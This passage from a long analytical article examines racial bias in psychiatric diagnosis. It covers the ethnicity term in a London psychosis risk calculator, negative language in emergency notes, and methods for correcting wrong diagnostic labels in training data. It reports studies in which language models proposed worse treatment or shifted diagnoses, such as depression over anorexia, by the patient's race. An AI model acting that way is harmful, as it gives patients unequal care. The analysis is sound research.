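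The calculator works with the hazard, which is the rate, at any given moment, at which patients who don't yet have the diagnosis receive it. A hazard ratio of 2 means that one group receives the diagnosis at twice the rate of another. The formula adds up a coefficient for each of the patient's characteristics, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives that characteristic's hazard ratio.

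*Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry* (Oliver, Spada and colleagues, 2021) gives the coefficients of a revised version. The coefficient for Black patients is 0.995 (95% confidence interval 0.865 to 1.125), which means a hazard ratio of about 2.7 (2.4 to 3.1) compared with white patients of the same age, gender and first diagnosis. The table shows it beside some of the others. Diagnoses are compared with the "at-risk mental state", a category early-detection clinics use for people with mild or brief psychotic symptoms.

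| Characteristic | Compared with | Coefficient | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 0.995 | 2.70 |
| Mixed ethnicity | White | 0.686 | 1.99 |
| Asian | White | 0.487 | 1.63 |
| Other ethnicity | White | 0.340 | 1.40 |
| Acute and transient psychotic disorder | At-risk mental state | 1.169 | 3.22 |
| Bipolar disorder | At-risk mental state | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| Non-bipolar mood disorder | At-risk mental state | −1.560 | 0.21 |
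| Anxiety disorder | At-risk mental state | −2.006 | 0.13 |

Oliver and colleagues tried the calculator on new patients between May 2018 and April 2019. It flagged anyone whose predicted risk of psychosis within two years was at least 5%. Because of the ethnicity coefficient, a Black patient reaches that threshold when an otherwise identical white patient would score 1.9%.

The calculator screened 3,722 patients, and the team alerted the clinicians of 115 of them. After exclusions, such as patients who had moved away, 88 remained. Black patients made up 17.7% of those screened and 23.9% of the 88 (21 patients), while white patients made up 60.4% of those screened and 39.8% of the 88. The 88 included 3.2% of the Black patients screened and 1.6% of the white patients screened.

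A patient's first diagnosis had even more influence than ethnicity. Of the 88 patients, 84 had bipolar disorder or an acute and transient psychotic disorder, and only three came from the 1,076 patients with other mood disorders. Ethnicity therefore made a difference mainly to patients with one of those first two diagnoses. Differences in diagnosis may also explain why the "other" ethnic group had the highest detection rate (4.5%) despite the smallest of the four coefficients, though that rate is based on only 18 patients.

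When a patient was flagged, the team only recommended a face-to-face assessment, and the clinician decided whether to refer the patient. Oliver and colleagues call the 5% threshold arbitrary and do not recommend it for clinical use.

### Real risk or inherited error

The coefficient may mean that Black patients in South London actually develop psychosis more often. British studies of new cases, one of them partly in southeast London, found rates several times as high among Black people as among white people. If that difference is real, a calculator that leaves out ethnicity would underestimate Black patients' risk, and too few of them would be offered an early assessment.

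The other reading is that clinicians record psychosis too readily in Black patients and the calculator has learned to reproduce their errors. A small error rate could explain the whole difference. The original study put the six-year risk of psychosis across all patients at about 3%. Suppose this is the true rate among white patients and clinicians diagnose them perfectly. A hazard ratio of 2.7 then implies a recorded rate of about 7.9% among Black patients. That could be their true rate, or the true rate could be 3%, with clinicians wrongly recording psychosis in 5% of the remaining Black patients over six years.

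Confusion between schizophrenia and psychotic mania may matter less here, because the calculator predicts psychotic disorders in general. A change in diagnosis from bipolar disorder without psychosis to schizophrenia is a bigger concern, because the calculator counts it as a new illness even though the clinician may only have reinterpreted the old one. Strakowski and colleagues worried about such changes in African American patients, and 62 of the 88 patients detected in London had bipolar disorder.

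The 2017 version partly guarded against this by leaving out patients who received a psychosis diagnosis within three months of their first diagnosis, because such a quick change may just correct an early mistake. Oliver and colleagues dropped the rule because it was impractical for screening new patients, and found that accuracy stayed about the same. But they measured accuracy against recorded diagnoses, which include the doubtful changes.

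All of the calculator's validation has this limitation. Its developers report Harrell's C, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one diagnosed sooner had the higher score. As with the AUC, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calculator scored 0.79 on the 54,716 test patients and 0.73 on 13,702 patients at a second trust. These results are respectable for five routine predictors, but they would be the same whether the extra diagnoses among Black patients were right or wrong, because the records would be the same. If the extra diagnoses were all wrong, deleting the ethnicity coefficient would make the calculator better at predicting illness but worse at predicting the records, so a developer who relied on Harrell's C would keep the coefficient.

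The trial's follow-up doesn't settle the question either. Within six months, nine of the 101 flagged patients the team could follow received a psychosis diagnosis, a cumulative risk of about 12% after allowing for incomplete follow-up. Among everyone screened, the risk was 1.6%. Nine cases are too few to compare ethnic groups. The diagnoses also came from the trust's records, and many clinicians knew that the calculator had flagged their patient, so some might have looked harder for psychosis and found it.

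### The successor models

*Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator* (2025) tested the calculator in a largely rural and coastal part of Southeast England. It keeps ethnicity as a predictor, with the weights from London, so a Black patient on the south coast gets a score that depends on how London clinicians diagnosed Black Londoners. Of the 63,922 patients in the sample, 95% were white and 0.9%, or roughly 575, were Black. Harrell's C was 0.67 for the original predictors and 0.71 for an extended set, but these main results are for the whole sample and so almost entirely reflect the calculator's performance in white patients.

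The extended set adds 14 symptoms and kinds of drug use that software finds in the clinical notes, including paranoia, delusions, irritability and poor insight. The software distinguishes "has" from "does not have" for diagnoses but only looks for a mention of symptoms, so a note that a patient denied feeling paranoid would count as a mention of paranoia. If clinicians ask Black patients about paranoia more often because they expect to find it, the question could raise the score whatever the patient answers.

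The researchers also consulted people with experience of mental illness. Younger participants liked that the calculator would treat everyone the same way and reduce clinicians' bias. The calculator applies one formula to everyone, but that formula includes a term for being Black, which was derived from clinicians' judgments.

A 2026 successor from the London trust predicts whether a patient will develop a psychotic disorder or bipolar disorder. According to The Mental Elf's *Spotting bipolar and psychosis risk earlier using routine clinical records*, its developers used records of more than 127,000 people and kept 28 predictors. The article does not list the predictors, so it is unclear whether ethnicity is one of them. It reports that the developers tested the model in different ethnic groups and found no significant differences in performance.

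That is more than the earlier versions offered, but it compares the model's predictions with recorded diagnoses in each group. A model can predict clinicians' mistakes in one group as accurately as it predicts their correct diagnoses in another. The combined outcome may help more, because a patient whose new bipolar disorder is mistaken for schizophrenia still counts as a case, so the model no longer learns that error. It could still learn from clinicians mistaking depression or the effects of trauma for psychosis.

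Krakowski describes another version, developed with 158,139 patients, which updates each patient's risk as new information enters the record. Updating raised Harrell's C by 0.035 on average. It also lets later notes influence the score, and a clinician who already suspects psychosis may write those notes differently.

### Bias by education in models and clinicians

The London developers chose to include ethnicity. A model can also treat groups differently when group membership isn't one of its inputs. Researchers tested 13 published models for this on patients in PRONIA, a study with 18 months of follow-up at clinics in Europe and Australia. The patients were at high risk of psychosis or had recent depression. Eleven of the models predicted who would develop psychosis, and two predicted how well patients would function socially and in roles such as work. The researchers also had clinicians'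 predictions for comparison.

The study could not test for racial bias because almost all the patients were white Europeans, so it compared men with women and more educated patients with less educated ones. On each of four measures, such as the false-positive rate, it treated a model as fair if one group's figure was between 0.8 and 1.25 times the other's. The results fell outside that range in 27 of 64 checks for gender and 34 of 64 for education.

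Many of these differences could have been due to chance, and none of the gender differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. Three models wrongly predicted psychosis significantly more often in less educated patients than in others, at 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 times the rate. Clinicians also tended to make this error more often with less educated patients. Overall, neither the models nor the clinicians were consistently more biased than the other.

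None of the 13 models used years of education as an input, but the three with significant differences used verbal IQ, childhood adjustment at school, or tests of memory and mental speed, all of which are related to education. Of the models that predicted psychosis, all but the one that used only genetic data had a higher false-positive rate in less educated patients. So deleting ethnicity from the London calculator might not remove its effect, particularly from the versions that use clinical notes.

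The comparison with clinicians is useful because a hospital that rejects a biased model goes back to clinicians who may be just as biased. It is less informative about the decisions clinicians make when they use a model. A clinician who already underestimates patients with little schooling might correct a model with the same tendency, but might also take a matching prediction as confirmation.

### Negative language in emergency notes

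Clinical notes can convey a clinician's attitude towards a patient as well as the patient's symptoms. Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, looked for a link between that attitude and the diagnosis. They collected the first emergency psychiatric note for each of 29,005 patients at a large US medical center. Of these, 8,114 received a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis, and the rest had anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression or a trauma-related disorder.

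The researchers used Mistral, a language model, to label each sentence as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view. They used the share of negative sentences in each note as a measure of exposure to clinician bias. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 90 labels by hand and agreed with about 78% of the negative ones.

Notes on patients diagnosed with schizophrenia averaged 28% negative sentences, compared with 22% in notes on other patients. The share of negative sentences was the strongest predictor of a schizophrenia diagnosis in a statistical model that also included age, sex, race, income and history of trauma and drug use. Black patients were significantly more likely than white patients to receive the diagnosis when the model left out this language measure, but the difference was no longer significant once it was added. The researchers conclude that the measure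 accounts for some of the apparent effect of race.

The published numbers support a narrower conclusion, that the difference in negative language is too small to account for the 15-point gap in schizophrenia diagnoses between Black and white patients. In the raw counts, 36% of the Black patients and 21% of the white patients had the diagnosis. Negative sentences made up about 24% of the notes both for Black patients and for the whole sample. Black patients had fewer negative sentences than most groups, but their notes were shorter.

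A high share of negative sentences raised the chance of a schizophrenia diagnosis more for Black patients than for white patients. The statistical model included an interaction term for this difference, which changes the meaning of the race term. Unless the researchers re-centered their measure of negative sentences, the race term now describes the racial gap only among patients whose notes contain none. The gap may have moved from the race term to the interaction term without shrinking.

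The size of the effects is also hard to interpret. Valentine and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.10 for Black patients before adding the language measure, but the raw counts give an odds ratio of 2.1. The statistics printed beside the results are from a linear regression, not the logistic regression that produces odds ratios. If the 1.10 also came from a linear regression, it corresponds to a gap of roughly 10 percentage points, which fits the raw counts much better.

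Severity of illness is the main alternative explanation. A patient shouting at voices will have more negative sentences in the notes than one with an anxiety disorder, even if the clinician is fair. The researchers reply that Mistral refused to label the most explicit sentences, so the worst symptoms may be missing from the measure. But fewer than 1% of sentences, including the refused ones, initially lacked a label, so the missing ones cannot have changed the averages much.

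Even if severity explains most of the link, developers have reason to worry because the same clinician may write the note and make the diagnosis in a single visit. A clinician who has already decided that a patient has schizophrenia may describe the patient as uncooperative or lacking insight. A model trained on the note would then use that description as independent evidence for the diagnosis.

### Language models and the race of the patient

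A large language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, which can include textbooks, case reports, news and fiction. So it can pick up the history of psychiatric diagnosis even if no one trains it on patient records.

Older, simpler language software already contained traces of that history. *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* examined word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Of the mental health terms tested, schizoaffective disorder was the closest to "African American". The association was weak, with a similarity of 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, and it depended on the wording. The closest term to "Black" was bipolar disorder, and "English" was also close to schizoaffective disorder.

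Newer models can diagnose a written case, so researchers can repeat on them the vignette experiments once done on psychiatrists. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave ten cases, covering five diagnoses, to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a smaller model adapted for medicine. Each case came in three versions, which left out race, implied that the patient was African American, or stated it. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the versions to score the 120 outputs for bias.

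The study found little bias in the diagnoses, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. NewMes-15 was the most biased and Gemini the least. With only ten cases, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on diagnosis. The raters also had to compare versions to score them, so they presumably knew which answers followed a mention of race, and this could have affected how they judged open-ended answers such as treatment plans.

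In a much larger experiment, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) found big differences in diagnosis. They wrote 1,152 vignettes and gave each one to ten models, for 11,520 outputs. Half the vignettes described a clear case of anorexia nervosa, and the other half were ambiguous and could also suggest depression or another eating disorder. Each vignette began with the patient's race, gender, age, income, English proficiency and type of area, while the clinical description stayed the same within each matched pair.

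In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. The next table shows how often they gave each diagnosis in the ambiguous cases.

| Patient's race or ethnicity | Anorexia nervosa | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |

Asian patients received the anorexia diagnosis most often, in 46.4% of cases. McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" than white patients to receive a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentage of Black patients who received the diagnosis was 2.5 times that of white patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients, with odds ratios from 2.7 to 11.7.

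The averages hide large differences by race and sex. In 720 outputs, the models never diagnosed depression in a white woman, while the published figures imply that they diagnosed it in around 90% of Black women. Among men, however, Black patients had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that white patients had. Real differences in how common the two illnesses are could not plausibly justify a jump from zero to 90% on the same symptoms. But such an absolute split across ten models is surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment with independently written cases.

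Requiring the models to name a single diagnosis may also have exaggerated the differences, because a slight preference for depression over anorexia would look the same as a strong one. The models were old by the time the paper appeared in September 2026. They included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but not GPT-5, which was already available when the researchers began collecting answers in October 2025.

In the Cincinnati studies, clinicians seemed to overlook mood disorders in Black patients, whereas these models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients overall. But the vignettes described weight loss, not psychosis. A closer test of whether models repeat the clinicians' error would give them a case of bipolar disorder with psychotic symptoms, leave the timing of the symptoms unclear and vary only the patient's race.

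### Null results and newer models

Other tests have found small racial effects or none. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial bias, whose results were mixed. In one study, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented groups. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* tested the model on diagnosis and triage. According to the review, its diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity.

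*Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* varied the patient's history of trauma instead of race. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the intended diagnosis every time. Llama missed it in more than a third of the cases of obsessive-compulsive disorder, usually choosing post-traumatic stress disorder. It made these errors only when the patient had experienced sexual trauma.

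A perfect score may only mean that the cases were easy. McCalla and colleagues found almost no bias in ten models when the cases were clear, but very large differences when the symptoms were ambiguous. A null result on textbook cases is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles patients whose diagnosis psychiatrists would dispute.

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model recommended more invasive treatment for Black patients than for white patients with the same image, and gave them a worse prognosis. The differences were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.016 and 0.055 points on the study's scales. The result may not apply to psychiatry, because an X-ray gives a model much more information than a vague account of low mood and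 weight loss.

### Why outputs do not reveal the training text responsible

If changing only the patient's race changes the model's diagnosis, race caused the change. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show how the model came to respond that way.

If a language model diagnosed schizophrenia more often in Black patients, it could have learned to do so from case reports by clinicians who misdiagnosed them. It could also have learned this from accurate summaries of studies that found higher rates of psychosis among Black people, from articles that criticize overdiagnosis and so repeatedly mention Black patients and schizophrenia together, or from news and fiction that portray Black men as dangerous. Any of these sources could produce the same answers.

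After a model has learned from text, developers usually adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, and the raters may prefer answers that fit their own expectations. McCalla and colleagues suggest comparing versions of a model from before and after this stage. In their results, Claude 3 Haiku diagnosed anorexia in 45.6% of the ambiguous cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.9%, but this difference can't isolate the effect of the ratings because the models belong to different generations and differ in many other ways.

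Researchers could test a particular source directly only by retraining the model without it and checking whether the effect disappeared. Retraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders rarely have access to the training text. If a developer skipped this test, assumed that old misdiagnoses caused the effect and added corrected records, the model might still change its diagnosis with the patient's race.

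## Correcting for label errors with estimated error rates

A developer who knew how often clinicians made mistakes could work backwards from their diagnoses. The formula used so far, recorded rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)π, goes from the true rate π to the recorded one. Rearranged, it gives

true rate = (recorded rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a hospital's records show schizophrenia in 60% of Black men with psychosis. If *a* is 0.47, the Cincinnati estimate for African American men, and *b* is 0.10, the true rate is 0.13/0.43, or about 30%.

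### How uncertain error rates affect the estimate

The figure of 0.47 comes from 8 of 17 men. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 72%, slightly wider than the approximate interval given earlier. The table shows the estimated true rate at the middle and both ends of this interval, for three values of *b*.

| False-positive label rate | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.10 | *b* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
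| *a* = 0.23 | 48% | 55% | 65% |
| *a* = 0.47 | 25% | 30% | 39% |
| *a* = 0.72 | −43% | −67% | −150% |

The negative rates are impossible. If clinicians recorded schizophrenia in 72% of the men without it, they must have recorded it less often in the men who had it for the overall figure to be as low as 60%. The developer can therefore rule out values of *a* above 0.60 for this hospital. With *b* at 0.10, true rates from 0% to 55% are still possible.

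The 0.10 is an assumption, since the Cincinnati study gives no value for *b*. In the London comparison by Hickling and colleagues, *b* was about 0.27 if all of Hickling's diagnoses were correct. Using that value would raise the estimate from 30% to 50%.

A developer also has to assume that error rates from one hospital apply at another. Overcorrection can be as harmful as no correction. In the earlier example of a hospital that made no errors, 40% of a group had schizophrenia. A developer who believed that *a* was 0.25 would lower the rate to 20%, treating 200 real cases in every 1,000 patients as errors. The formula can't determine how much of the racial gap is error, because the developer has to decide that first to choose *a*.

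### Correcting the loss during training

Developers can build the same arithmetic into training. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the label. If a model gives a man a 20% chance of schizophrenia and his recorded label is schizophrenia, the loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.609. If the label is something else, the loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.223.

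*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) introduced a correction for binary labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2017) extended it to any number of categories, named it backward correction, and added an alternative called forward correction.

Backward correction changes the loss. The program works out the loss for both possible labels, *L*₁ if the label is schizophrenia and *L*₀ if it is not, and combines them:

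- schizophrenia recorded: [(1 − *a*)*L*₁ − *bL*₀] / (1 − *a* − *b*)
- schizophrenia not recorded: [(1 − *b*)*L*₀ − *aL*₁] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the man above, with *a* = 0.47 and *b* = 0.10, a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia gives a corrected loss of (0.53 × 1.609 − 0.10 × 0.223)/0.43 = 1.93. Any other diagnosis gives (0.90 × 0.223 − 0.47 × 1.609)/0.43 = −1.29. These losses are correct on average, though they look odd individually. Clinicians record schizophrenia in 47% of the men who don't have it, so the average loss for such men is 0.47 × 1.93 + 0.53 × (−1.29) = 0.22, the same as with a correct label.

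In practice, the negative losses can let a flexible model lower its loss without limit by memorizing which men have no recorded schizophrenia and pushing its predictions for them towards zero. The model can do this without learning anything about illness.

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction that goes into it:

1. The model estimates the man's true chance of schizophrenia, here 20%.
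2. The program uses the error matrix to convert this into the chance that a clinician would record schizophrenia: 0.47 + 0.43 × 0.20 = 55.6%.
3. It compares the 55.6% with the recorded label. The loss is −ln 0.556 = 0.59 if the record says schizophrenia and −ln 0.444 = 0.81 if it does not.
4. After training, the developer removes the conversion and uses the estimate from the first step.

If clinicians recorded schizophrenia in 55.6% of similar men, the loss is lowest when the model's own estimate is 20%, which is correct if the error-rate matrix is accurate.

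Each group needs its own matrix. The table shows the loss for the same 20% prediction in both Cincinnati groups, with *a* = 0.15 for the low-error group and *b* = 0.10 for both.

| Correction | Schizophrenia recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None, either group | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Backward, high-error group | 1.93 | −1.29 |
| Backward, low-error group | 1.79 | −0.05 |
| Forward, high-error group | 0.59 | 0.81 |
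| Forward, low-error group | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Using one matrix for everyone would leave much of the bias in place. Across all 79 Cincinnati patients with an affective disorder, *a* is 17/79, or about 0.22. With that value, a man in the high-error group who has no chance of schizophrenia still gets a score of about 37%, compared with 47% without correction. The training program needs each patient's race to pick the right matrix, but the finished model need not use it.

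*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* notes that corrections of this kind can recover the best possible classifier from wrong labels if the matrix is accurate. The main difficulty is getting an accurate matrix.

### Estimating error rates from anchor points

Some methods estimate *a* and *b* from the recorded labels alone. In the high-error group, an uncorrected model gives a man who certainly doesn't have schizophrenia a score of 47%, which is *a*, and a man who certainly does a score of 90%, which is 1 − *b*. Cases whose true condition is certain are called anchor points, and a developer who could find them could read the error rates from their scores.

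*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* describes the usual procedure, which Patrini and colleagues used:

1. Train a model to estimate each patient's chance of receiving each recorded diagnosis.
2. For each diagnosis, find the patient with the highest estimated chance of receiving it, and assume that this patient certainly has that condition.
3. Take that patient's estimated chances as the error rates for the condition.

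The procedure assumes every condition has some unmistakable cases, which is doubtful in psychosis. Suppose even the clearest cases in the high-error group had either a 20% or an 80% chance of schizophrenia. Their scores would be 55.6% and 81.4%, so the developer would estimate *a* at 0.56 and *b* at 0.19. The hospital with a recorded rate of 60% would get a corrected rate of 17% instead of 30%.

The procedure is also fragile because it relies on the model's score for a single patient, and neural networks often give unreliable probabilities. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* proposes finding a set of patients in whom one recorded diagnosis is as concentrated as possible, then counting the labels in that set. The paper proves a limit on the error, which has two parts. One part is due to chance and, with two diagnoses and 95% confidence, is about 27 percentage points for a set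 of 100 patients and under 3 points for 10,000. The other depends on how many patients in the set don't have the condition. In tests on handwritten digits and letters, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off.

Both methods assume that, within a group, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true condition. Consistent mistakes about one kind of patient violate that assumption. The next table describes an invented hospital whose clinicians nearly always misdiagnose mania with paranoid delusions as schizophrenia in Black men.

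| True condition | Men | Recorded as schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Mania with paranoid delusions | 300 | 285 (95%) |
| Other affective psychosis | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 490 (49%) |

A well-fitted model scores the three kinds of patient at 90%, 95% and 5%. The anchor-point method treats the highest-scoring man, who has paranoid mania, as a certain case of schizophrenia, and so estimates *b* at 0.05. It estimates *a* at 0.05 from the lowest score. Correcting the recorded rate with these figures gives (0.49 − 0.05)/0.90, which is still 49%, although the true rate is 20%. Using the 300 highest-scoring men would only make the wrong estimate more precise, because they all have paranoid mania.

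Knowing the true average error rates would correct the total but not the individual diagnoses. Clinicians recorded schizophrenia in 310 of the 800 men without it, so *a* is about 0.39, and *b* is 0.10. With those rates the formula gives exactly 20%. But forward correction with the same rates would give every man with paranoid mania a 100% chance of schizophrenia, because clinicians recorded it in 95% of them, and the matrix predicts only 90% even for men who certainly have it.

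### Finding and removing wrong labels

Other methods, such as the one in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021), look for the individual labels that are wrong. A developer scores each patient for each diagnosis with a model trained on other patients, so that the model can't have memorized the patient's own label. The threshold for each diagnosis is the average score for that diagnosis among the patients recorded as having it. If a patient's score for a diagnosis other than the recorded one is above that diagnosis's threshold, the method counts the label as a probable error. The developer can use these counts to estimate the error matrix, and can remove or change the suspect labels.

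The method assumes that a model trained on the labels will usually disagree with the wrong ones. In the invented hospital, both thresholds come out at about 89%, and the method flags 60 labels:

- 25 men with other affective psychoses whom clinicians had wrongly recorded as having schizophrenia
- 20 men with schizophrenia whom clinicians had missed
- 15 men with paranoid mania whom clinicians had diagnosed correctly

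If the developer changes all 60 labels, the first 45 changes fix errors and the last 15 introduce new ones. The 285 men with mania who were wrongly diagnosed with schizophrenia keep that label, because the model also predicts schizophrenia for them. The recorded rate rises from 49% to 50%.

Small-loss selection uses a similar idea during training. Li, Luo and Aickelin (2025) explain in *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records* that neural networks typically learn from correctly labelled cases before they memorize wrong labels, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks low-loss cases for the other to learn from. DivideMix sorts cases into two clusters by loss, treats those in the high-loss cluster as unlabelled and fills in their labels from the model's predictions.

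A model easily learns a mistake that experts make consistently, so the wrong labels have a low loss. In the invented hospital, a wrong diagnosis of schizophrenia in a man with paranoid mania has a loss of 0.05, a correct diagnosis of schizophrenia has a loss of 0.11, and a correct diagnosis of paranoid mania has a loss of 3.00. Small-loss selection would discard the 15 correct diagnoses of mania first and the 285 wrong diagnoses last.

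*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* found this failure in an experiment with simulated errors. The researchers blurred or otherwise degraded small photographs of ten kinds of object, had four image-recognition models label them, and then trained new models on the original photographs with those labels. The table compares the results with those from an older benchmark, in which the errors came from poorly trained models labeling undamaged photographs.

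| Source of the wrong labels | Labels that are wrong | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained models | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Photographs with low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Photographs with random speckle | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

Each row had almost the same number of errors, but in the degraded photographs the errors were concentrated. In the low-contrast set, the share of images labelled "cat" rose by 19 percentage points, and only about a quarter of those images showed cats. Both correction methods then did much worse than ordinary training. When only about a tenth of the labels were wrong, Co-teaching still improved results by about two points.

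Structured errors can also do more damage to ordinary training than random ones. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort items such as books and web pages into categories and used its mistakes as wrong labels. For example, the language model put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". On a collection of history books with 32% of the labels wrong, a model trained with these mistakes classified 66.5% of books correctly, compared with 82.4% when the same number of errors was random. The language model's mistakes did more harm than random ones in nine of the ten datasets.

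### Tests on health records and medical images

Corrections have worked well on health records when researchers added random label errors themselves. Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, predicted COVID-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of emergency patients at four English hospital trusts. In the training data, they changed up to 40% of the positive labels to negative and 0.5% of the negative labels to positive. Their preferred method penalized the model for giving different predictions to patients with similar features. When 40% of the positive labels were wrong, the method raised the AUC on all five test sets by 0.02 to 0.04. On one set of 22,857 visits, the AUC rose from 0.830 to 0.863, close to the 0.868 from ordinary training without added errors. With 10% of the positive labels changed, the method made little difference.

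The method works because a patient with a wrong label usually has neighbors with correct ones. In the invented hospital, however, a man with paranoid mania has neighbors with the same wrong diagnosis, so a penalty for differing from them would reinforce the error. The added errors were also mostly missed cases, whereas the Cincinnati study found false positives.

Li and colleagues simulated label errors that depended on the case, using two collections of hospital records and 13 other datasets of measurements over time. They judged the methods by F1 score, which combines how many cases of a category a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that category, and has a maximum of 1. With 40% of labels wrong, the average score across the 15 datasets was 0.563 for ordinary training, 0.575 for Co-teaching and 0.737 for their method, which uses losses to decide which labels to trust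 and which to adjust. Most of that gain came from the non-medical datasets. On the hospital records, their method's advantage was about 2%.

In one of the hospital datasets, three of the older methods sometimes gave every patient the same prediction and still scored 0.86, because most patients belonged to one category. A developer who looked only at the score could have concluded that the correction had worked.

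Results with real errors are much weaker. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on simulated errors and on three datasets whose original labels contained real ones. In the first, community health workers had graded diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and an expert panel supplied the correct grades. The second also contained retinal photographs, which ophthalmologists had relabelled. In the third, software had extracted diagnoses from chest X-ray reports, and radiologists labelled the test images. The table shows accuracy at the end of training for five of the methods.

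| Method | Approach | Simulated errors: tissue images, 50% wrong | Real errors: community eye screening | Real errors: other retinal photographs | Real errors: chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No correction | 56.5% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| T-Revision | Estimated error matrix | 53.1% | 40.2% | 57.8% | 33.6% |
| VolMinNet | Estimated error matrix | 54.0% | 47.5% | 54.2% | 28.6% |
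| Co-teaching | Small-loss selection | 86.5% | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | Small-loss selection and relabelling | 82.4% | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| SCE | Loss less sensitive to wrong labels | 56.2% | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |

Co-teaching gained 30 points with simulated errors but lost 2 to 8 points with real ones. The methods that estimate an error matrix did no better than ordinary training, even with simulated errors. Their main assumption is that errors don't depend on the case, but the simulated errors did. SCE, which neither identifies errors nor estimates their rates, was the only one of the five methods to beat ordinary training on all three real datasets.

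On the community screening photographs, accuracy fell to 46.4% with ordinary training because the model eventually memorized wrong labels. The version of the model that best matched a separate set of uncorrected labels had an accuracy of 59.4%. Choosing that version is simpler than using any of the ten methods, and none of them did as well when their versions were chosen the same way.

The real datasets differ from the simulated one in the source of their errors and also in having some rare categories. Small-loss selection tends to treat correct labels in rare categories as errors, because a model learns those categories slowly. Ma and colleagues showed this on photographs of skin lesions with simulated errors in 20% of the labels. Early in training, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two of the seven categories, and its accuracy on both was zero. Small-loss selection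 could likewise discard correctly labelled examples from a small group of patients whose illness looks unlike the majority's, leaving the model inaccurate for that group.

The researchers then adapted DISC, another of the ten methods, by setting a separate threshold for trusting labels in each category and making the model less confident early in training. At the end of training, the adapted method was 11, 3 and 4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on the three real datasets. Much of this advantage came from avoiding memorization, since the two methods' peak accuracies during training differed by less than two points.

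None of these experiments made label errors more common in one racial group, so they don't directly test the problem in the schizophrenia records. The community screening data come closest, because their wrong labels were health workers' judgments.

### Why records alone cannot reveal case-dependent errors

The failures in the invented hospital all occur because the error rates are not identifiable from the records, a problem that better software would not solve. Under instance-dependent noise, *a* and *b* can differ for every kind of patient. For the men with paranoid mania, the developer knows only that clinicians recorded schizophrenia in 95% of them. The records would be the same whether none of these men had schizophrenia and *a* was 0.95 for them, or 95% had it and the clinicians made no mistakes.

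*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) describes how much harder the problem becomes when label errors depend on the patient's features. Each number in the error matrix is then an unknown function of all those features, and there can be thousands of them.

Researchers make progress by adding assumptions. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several and points out that they are difficult to verify. The most common ones do not suit consistent errors by experts:

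- **Similar cases have similar error rates.** Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, use this assumption and report better results than earlier methods on four synthetic and two real datasets. It makes estimates steadier, but both explanations for the men with paranoid mania satisfy it.
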